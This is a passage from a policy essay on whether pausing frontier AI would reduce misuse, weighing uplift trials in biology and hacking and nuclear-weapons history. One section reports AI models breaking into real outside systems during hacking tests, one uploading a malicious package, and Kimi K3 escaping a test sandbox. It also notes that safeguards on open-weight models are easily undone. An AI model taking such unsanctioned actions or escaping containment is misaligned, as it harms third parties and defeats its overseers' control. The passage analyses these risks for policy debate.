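A few dozen striking cases don't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that counts only the users it caught. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October by the 29th, when it published its report. Some of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognising such attacks.

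Another measure is the share of known software flaws that attackers exploit, but a steady share can hide a growing problem. For example, if the number of flaws recorded rises from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% of each year's flaws, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000.

Counts of exploited software flaws don't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't. They also leave out break-ins with stolen passwords, which account for much of what the ShinyHunters group did.

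## What tests show about attackers' gains and defenders' head start

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much AI adds to what people could do without it. They give volunteers the same task and randomly assign half of them to use AI and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Judges who don't know who had AI then score the results. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally skilled at the start, so a large enough difference in scores can be attributed to the AI.

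Old trials still help test premise 3. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so a trial of last year's best models is a fair guide to what anyone can download this year.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. They worked four hours a day for eight weeks without a teacher or written procedures, and had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included useless ones. Seventy-seven of them could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous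 requests switched off.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 55% without, but that gap could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not know enough to notice.

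The trial doesn't prove that AI was useless, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest gain is therefore quite possible, and a fivefold gain is very unlikely. The volunteers also didn't have to set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, both of which would be hard for a terrorist.

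### Problems on a computer

Novices gain much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those without (the plausible range was 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

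This trial had a weaker design than the laboratory one. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random, and a few found some of the test questions online. These flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold gain.

The most likely reason for the different results is that laboratory biology takes practical skill as well as knowledge. METR (2026), a research organisation whose researcher Luca Righetti helped to run the laboratory trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet o3 was among the models the trial's volunteers could use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But it adds that AI agents have beaten the median expert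 on laboratory automation tasks. If robots take over more of the physical work, novices' lack of practical skill will be less of a safeguard.

### People who already know biology

A state's weapons programme would employ trained biologists, who can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists a 2024 trial in which Anthropic gave 30 experts access to Claude 3 and found no significant uplift. Anthropic later reported a trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials from that period tested planning how to acquire a biological weapon and had very few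 participants. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards partly because of the model's result in the trial.

In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists alongside Claude Mythos Preview. On planning tasks, they scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. The trials from 2024 to 2026 used different tasks and people, so their results aren't directly comparable, but newer models seem to help more with planning. Nobody appears to have published a trial of trained biologists working in a laboratory, which would be the most informative about the risk from a rogue state.

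### How much the lag protects against biological misuse

The laboratory volunteers got access to GPT-5 partway through the trial, when OpenAI released it. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 did about as well as GPT-5 in the American government's tests, so a novice with an open-weight model today probably has at least as much help as those volunteers. Their results suggest that that much help is not enough to make a virus.

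Open-weight models' lag of some months behind the leading models gives no protection as far as biological knowledge alone is concerned. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on 200 questions about laboratory work. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks out exactly the true ones. The median expert biologist, answering questions in their own area, scored below 33%. All 13 models scored above 43%, and Kimi K3 came first with 59%. The remaining obstacles for an attacker are materials, equipment and practice, which don't depend on how far open-weight models trail the leaders.

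### Hacking without a skilled hacker

Hacking requires no laboratory work, and an AI agent can type the commands itself, so tests of a model working alone are more informative about hacking than about biology. But these tests don't measure how much AI adds to what criminals can already do, because they have no comparison group of criminals working without it.

Open-weight models are well behind on the hardest tests, such as the browser attacks that Kimi K3 failed to complete. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 had no verified successes on the company's hardest set of challenges, although it was much more reliable than the older GLM-5.2 over long attacks.

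K3 did better against easier targets. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack, but a ransomware gang can choose companies without one.

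Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one attempt to attack this simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4 got less far, but a criminal could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. So a model several months behind the frontier is probably capable enough to attack poorly protected organisations, though attacks on well-tested software such as browsers still seem to require a frontier model.

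K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. Anyone who has a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so safeguards on open-weight models are not durable.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. For comparison, Moonshot trained a similar version without these measures. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81% and the unfiltered one 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its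 hacking skills* (2026).

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro kept 48 of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered version had gained over the previous model, probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer that wants to sell a good programming model can evidently remove only part of its hacking ability by filtering.

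Moonshot said that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule still lets it publish models that match the leaders' at hacking, so the limit rises as the leaders' models improve. If the leaders halted and Moonshot kept to the rule, its open-weight models could become no better at hacking than the leaders' existing models. The rule is voluntary, so Moonshot could drop it.

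Reflection AI's standard also depends on what other developers have released. The company rated Beam's risk as "Limited", meaning the model adds no material danger relative to comparable open-weight models. Under such a standard, one reckless release makes it easier for every later developer to justify releasing an equally capable model.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Premise 4 depends on what defenders do before the same ability reaches attackers. The best test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for general release, so it gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. The first members of Project Glasswing, as the programme is called, included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is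 Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models.

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but attackers also need to exploit them, which means writing code that uses a flaw to break in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately. To measure exploitation, it combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

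The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But these organisations were also spending far more on finding flaws, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

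This matters for a halt because better exploitation helps attackers most, while defenders mainly need to find flaws. If existing models can find most flaws, a developer that has stopped training can still help defenders by letting them use its current models for free. The newest model saves defenders some work, though, because it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. Cloudflare, which also tried the model, reported few false alarms.

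Within weeks of Mythos Preview's release, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI cautions that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Glasswing members received. Even so, if Anthropic had stopped just before Mythos, OpenAI would soon have had a model nearly as good at hacking. OpenAI, which runs a programme similar to Glasswing called Daybreak, could have offered that model to defenders.

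### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months, and describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. The lag is useful only if defenders can fix their software in that time.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. So only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed seven months after Glasswing began, a period as long as the lag itself. The true figure may be higher, because maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Anthropic also presumably reported many of the flaws long after April, which left less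 time to fix them. The maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and finding flaws faster doesn't give them more time to write and test fixes.

Large companies can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. A head start therefore helps Microsoft's customers more than it helps people who depend on a small free program. But even Microsoft's customers are safe only after they install the fixes, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

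The case of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, shows how little time there can be at this last stage. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would act before the fixes were in place. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

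The PHP case supports premise 4 because researchers using the leaders' models found the flaws and maintainers repaired them before any known mass attack. But once the flaws were public, website owners had only days to install the repairs.

A simple calculation shows how repair speed and the lag interact. Suppose defenders learn of a set of flaws on the day a leader's model arrives, and it takes them h months to fix half of those still open. When a follower catches up after L months, the share still open is 2^(−L/h):

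| Time to fix half the flaws | Still open after 6 months | Still open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 months | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% |

A longer lag helps defenders most when repairs are neither fast nor very slow. If repairs are fast, six months is enough, and if they are very slow, defenders are still badly exposed after a year.

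The 12-month column shows roughly what defenders would get if the leaders halted just after giving them a new model and followers then advanced at half their earlier speed. Halting just before the new model would delay attackers but give defenders no head start. The best time for leaders to stop, if the goal is to protect software, would therefore be when defenders already have a strong model and many known flaws to fix, which is close to the situation since April 2026. The leaders would still have to let defenders use their models during the halt.

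Defenders against biological weapons would gain less from a lead of a few months. Amodei, arguing for faster approval in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation. He expects AI to speed up medical research and thinks reforming approval may help defend against biological attacks. Until that happens, six months is far too short to develop and approve a new medicine, though it might be enough to improve the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

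### When the leaders' own models break in

Leading developers also cause some harm by continuing their work, even when no hostile actor is involved. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judges the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It finds no attempt to hide what they had done.

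Other developers and testers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed to CNN that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, and Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking evaluation.

Followers' models can do this too. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got out of a closed test environment in Britain and onto the internet through a configuration flaw, though it caused no direct harm. A halt by the leaders alone would not end such incidents, and people would also keep testing existing models. But with a halt, the next mistake in a test setup would involve a model no better at breaking in than today's. These incidents are also evidence that careful developers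 are not reliably careful, since they were testing for this kind of danger and still let their models reach strangers' computers.

### A new model to steal

Each new frontier model is also a new target for thieves, and a state that steals one early is barely behind its developer. Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, doesn't remove this danger and may make the model more attractive to steal, because spies then have no legal way to use it.

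Amodei writes that Mythos Preview proved that AI models are tools of "global and national strategic consequence", and he wants the law to require strong protection for model weights. If he is right about the value of these models, leading developers who keep training without that protection are making strategic weapons they may be unable to guard.

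## Nuclear weapons: did restraint or racing spread them?

During the Second World War, the United States rushed to build the atomic bomb, largely because it feared Germany might build one first. After 1950 it rushed to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, largely because it feared the Soviet Union might do so first. Historians can now compare those fears with what the two rivals were actually doing, which nobody can yet do for AI. The bomb's later spread to poorer and more isolated countries is also evidence about premise 3, because we know fairly well where those countries got their designs and equipment.

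### The German bomb

German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), most of the scientists who called for the American bomb project and worked on it did so mainly because they feared Hitler would get a bomb. The fear was reasonable, but the German project never came close to building one. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, cites an estimate that the German project employed about 1,000 people. When Germany's armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg asked for so little money that the minister concluded the scientists weren't serious.

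*Are you really in a race?* uses the episode to warn AI developers against assuming that they have a rival. The episode also shows that the American project outlived its original purpose. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, but very few of his colleagues did.

The Soviet project was also small. In early 1945 it had at most about as many people as the German one, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more. Soviet leaders knew a lot about the American project from their spies but felt no urgency, even when the first American test was imminent, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it.

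So premise 1 was false for Germany, and the Soviet Union began to race only after the United States had won. But an American halt probably would not have prevented a Soviet bomb. Physicists in several countries were pursuing the same ideas before the war, and Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without American secrets, but more slowly.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to slow Germany down by persuading other physicists to withhold their results, though not to stop their research. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how close he came to succeeding.

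In March 1939 Szilard, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University found that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay their papers. Szilard's group then proposed a wider scheme in which physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists and a rival American group agreed to support the plan.

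Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. They also risked losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken news report had led them to think an American team had already announced the result. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. A British physicist then warned his government, and German physicists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Both countries started official research.

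One laboratory's refusal was enough to end the scheme. But Weart also notes that the French knew of it mainly as the idea of two refugees with no standing at Columbia, and might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to keep the result secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Scientists also set up controls on publication without the government. By the summer of 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, had persuaded American journals to send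 papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what they could print.

However, secrecy could also alert rivals. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, though he could not learn from this how to do the work himself. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, in the New York Review of Books, doubts that the letter would have been enough by itself, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. AI companies that keep their methods secret run less risk of alerting rivals, since everyone already knows what they are trying to build.

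### How much time did spies save?

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet atomic bomb was essentially a copy of that design. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

*The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a blog post by the company MiGFlug, reports that historians credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. A company blog is a weak source for this figure. If the figure is right, the Soviet Union would have needed five or six years without espionage, and copying shortened the lag by between a fifth and a third. The Institute for Progress attributes a larger reduction, of half, to distillation in AI.

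Copying saved so little time because a drawing of a bomb doesn't provide the plutonium to make one. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, estimated that it saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. So one lucky find saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying. Technical problems then shut the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year.

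Soviet designers also had ideas of their own. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, their second bomb, tested in 1951, had improvements that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the project, had kept out of the first. They copied the American design for the first bomb because they were in a hurry and knew it worked.

American officials had overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, but they underestimated the Soviet Union's. Most atomic scientists predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, yet weeks before the Soviet test the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. These opposite errors are a reason not to rely on any single estimate of how long China would take to catch up in AI.

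### The case for not building the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can release about 1,000 times as much energy as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. After the Soviet atomic test that year, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies called for a crash programme to develop it. They argued that the Soviet Union was bound to succeed eventually, so restraint would at best make the United States a second-class power.

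The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, about an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the meeting opposed it, although they thought such an effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected that the bomb's power had no limit and that its use would mean exterminating civilians. The members wanted to halt only this weapon, and they recommended producing more material for atomic bombs, developing smaller ones for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient.

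They also answered the objection that the Soviet Union would go ahead anyway. Six members wrote that an American hydrogen bomb wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They thus accepted premise 1 for the sake of argument and denied premise 4. The six wanted to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspections.

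On 31 January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, neither the American nor the Soviet government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, and its author believes they missed a great opportunity for arms control. Fermi and Rabi's proposal was therefore never tested.

Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb to Beria in the summer of 1949, but he had not acted. When he learned of Truman's announcement, he immediately asked for draft orders, which Stalin signed before the end of February. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because its enemy would have it, as Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

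The evidence that the United States started the hydrogen bomb race is mixed. Two Soviet teams had been studying hydrogen bombs since 1948, when Fuchs passed on early American ideas. Peierls writes that Kurchatov turned to the new weapon as soon as he had tested the atomic bomb. Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb probably sped up a programme that the Soviet Union would have pursued anyway.

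### What would the United States have risked by waiting?

The most useful attempt to answer this is *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York 1975). Herbert York, who had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared what happened with two alternatives in which Truman took the committee's advice.

In both alternatives, the Soviet Union ignores American restraint. The United States continues to improve its atomic bombs and still tests one called King, of 500 kilotons (equal to 500,000 tons of TNT), by November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tests a bomb of similar size that gets part of its energy from fusion, as it did in reality. The Americans detect the fusion and start a crash programme of their own.

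The United States took a little under three years from Truman's decision to its first true hydrogen bomb, a ten-megaton device called Mike. If it had instead started in August 1953 and taken as long, it would have had the bomb in April 1956. York thinks the Americans might have been up to seven months quicker, because by 1953 they would have had better computers, more theory and results from boosted-bomb tests.

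The two alternatives differ only in when the Soviet Union tests a true hydrogen bomb. In the "worst plausible" world, it does so in November 1955, as it actually did. In the "most probable" world, it takes until 1957 or 1958, because no American test has shown that a much better design exists.

| | What happened | Worst plausible | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crash programme begins | January 1950 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
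| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American lead | Three years | Roughly none | About one to three years |

York thought that even a tie would not have endangered the United States. Going from a first test to a large number of usable weapons takes years, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. It also had about 1,000 atomic bombs in 1953, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. York thought waiting also brought a small chance, well under even, of a much better outcome, since Truman's and Stalin's successors were more interested in limiting arms and might have agreed not to build the weapon at all.

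### Objections to York's dates

York assumed that Mike had stimulated the Soviet designers and that its fallout might have given them useful clues. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) goes further, arguing that the fallout may have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had been under extreme compression. But evidence from Russian archives contradicts both ideas. Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike and weren't even sure it had been a fusion bomb.

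This weakens York's reasoning more than his conclusion. Holloway now thinks a later American test, the 15-megaton Bravo of March 1954, seems to have prompted the Soviet designers to find the right design. In York's alternative worlds, the United States tests no hydrogen bomb until late 1955 at the earliest, so Bravo doesn't happen. The Soviet Union would still have lacked that prompt, though we can only guess how long this would have delayed its hydrogen bomb.

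A second objection concerns the Soviet bomb of August 1953, which York treated as a step the Americans had sensibly skipped. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, show that the bomb was a usable weapon that aircraft could drop, and argue that it probably helped its designers find the later, better design. An early Soviet sketch of the later design has the 1953 bomb inside it. If Wellerstein and Geist are right, Soviet scientists were better placed to succeed without American help than York believed, and his worst plausible world becomes more likely.

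It might also have been slightly worse than York thought. By August 1955 the Soviet Union was ready to test a larger version of its 1953 bomb, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, more than three times that of King, the biggest bomb the Americans have at that point in York's account. But the Soviet bomb required large amounts of scarce materials, and the Soviet Union dismantled the few it had made once the better design worked.

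York's American dates are also open to doubt, because a government can't decide when an invention will happen. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial idea in early 1951, about 14 months after Truman's decision. At the time, scientists were finishing calculations for a test that the United States had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. If a later programme had taken twice as long to find the idea and the rest of the work had gone no faster, the first American hydrogen bomb would have come around mid-1957, roughly a year and a half after the Soviet one.

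In that case, the United States would for a time have had more bombs but much smaller ones. The danger would have depended on what the bombs were for. A Russian study that Holloway describes concluded that America's atomic bombs of 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union, whereas its hydrogen bombs of 1957 could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. But the committee wanted bombs to deter an attack, not to win a war, and several hundred atomic bombs would probably have been enough to deter one. The evidence for York's dates is weaker than it looks, but his main conclusion, that waiting would not have been a disaster, still seems right to me.

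His alternative worlds amount to a conditional halt, in which the United States stops, watches the Soviet Union, and starts again when the Soviets show that they haven't stopped. The plan depends on the United States detecting the Soviet test and being strong enough to survive a late restart.

### From Kennedy's forecast to nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four had them at the time. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them.

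Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the first five may keep their weapons while promising to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections. Nearly every country has joined. The gap between Kennedy's forecast and today's total doesn't measure what the treaty achieved, however, because Kennedy was warning of a danger and may have exaggerated it. There are at least three other explanations, and each fits some countries better than others:

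| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty | Sweden gave up its weapons research at about the time it signed | North Korea joined, cheated and left |
| American protection | Japan and West Germany never built a bomb | France built one as a member of NATO, and Sweden stopped without a formal guarantee |
| Sanctions and pressure | South Korea and Taiwan ended secret programmes | Pakistan and North Korea carried on |
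| Technical difficulty | Libya failed after decades of trying | North Korea succeeded despite its poverty |

These causes are hard to separate because the United States often used them together. In the 1970s, for example, it pressed South Korea, which depended on American troops, to drop its programme and ratify the treaty. Sanctions are especially hard to judge. When the threat of sanctions works, the country stops before anyone imposes them, so the sanctions we can observe are mostly the ones that failed. Rich countries such as Japan and Germany could surely have built a bomb, so difficulty can't be the main reason they don't have one.

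Free Beacon argued in August 2026 that the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts against an AI version of it. Five countries had the bomb when the treaty took effect, and four more have acquired it since. The article credits American protection with stopping most allies from building their own, and notes that South Korea and Japan are reconsidering now that they trust that protection less. It concludes that the United States can't offer similar guarantees for AI, because cyberattacks are already so common that no sensible leader would give up the best defences on a promise that others would punish an attacker.

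The point about protection is good, but the count is misleading. Israel is widely believed to have had its first bombs by 1967, before the treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so only North Korea acquired the bomb after promising not to. One such case in more than 50 years looks more like success than failure. Holloway, who worries a good deal about nuclear weapons, calls the wider non-proliferation system "fairly successful".

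This reply works less well for AI, because a single developer that breaks an agreement and publishes a model's weights makes the model available to anyone who wants it, whereas a new nuclear state doesn't give the bomb to everyone else. An AI treaty with the same failure rate could control who trains frontier models and still do little to keep those models from criminals.

The treaty is also a poor comparison for a joint halt, because it didn't require the leading nuclear powers to stop building weapons. They had accumulated about 70,000 by the mid-1980s, while nearly all other countries had none. An AI agreement on that model would stop other countries but let the United States and China continue. A joint halt would also require those two, which have the most to give up, to stop.

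### Khan, Libya and North Korea

Rogue states have obtained much of their nuclear technology from existing programmes. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took home designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate out the uranium needed for a bomb, along with knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistan used the designs to build its own weapons.

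Khan then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya over about 15 years, through a network of workshops and middlemen in several countries. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received bomb drawings that Pakistan had obtained from China. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship stopped on its way to Libya with thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in early 2004.

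Libya had bomb drawings, a supplier and oil money, but it assembled only small numbers of centrifuges and produced no material for a bomb.

North Korea got further because it did more of the work itself. The Soviet Union had trained its scientists and supplied a small research reactor. North Korea then built a larger reactor, modelled on a design that Britain had made public, and took the plutonium for its first test, in 2006, from the spent fuel. Khan's centrifuges gave it a second way to make bomb material. According to American intelligence, it also helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

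These cases support premise 3, since dangerous technology did reach hostile states, but it came from programmes that continued. The sources included a civilian company operating in three democracies, a Chinese weapons programme that the Soviet Union had helped to start, and Pakistan, itself a follower. Sweden's decision to stop trying to build a bomb did not lead any other country to get one. This favours the counter-claim that fewer programmes would leave less to steal or buy. However, the United States never stopped, so these cases can't show what would have happened if the leader had.

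### Uranium and files

Fuchs's information shortened the Soviet bomb project, which still took four years, and Libya's drawings did not produce a weapon. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Chips are the nearest counterpart to uranium and plutonium, though they matter far more for training a frontier model than for using one. Even control of a physical material can be brief. In December 1945 the general in charge of the American bomb project claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union searched for more uranium and eventually found all it needed.

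York's plan to wait and watch would also work poorly for AI. The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive debris in the air, using a detection system it had set up just in time. Holloway writes that without this system the test might have stayed secret. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air. Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing, and a developer can keep a finished model private for months. A country that halts AI development and plans to resume when a rival catches up would need another way to know when that happens, such as inspections.

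Truman could also decide for the whole American programme, whereas an AI company that stops decides only for itself. Its domestic competitors can immediately hire its staff and take its customers. AI companies are also in business to sell access to what they make. Khan needed years, a chain of factories and secrecy to supply three governments, and no terrorist group or criminal gang is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon. A company that publishes a model's weights can supply governments, terrorists and criminals within hours, usually without breaking any law.

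## Biological and chemical weapons: a leader stops and a rival cheats

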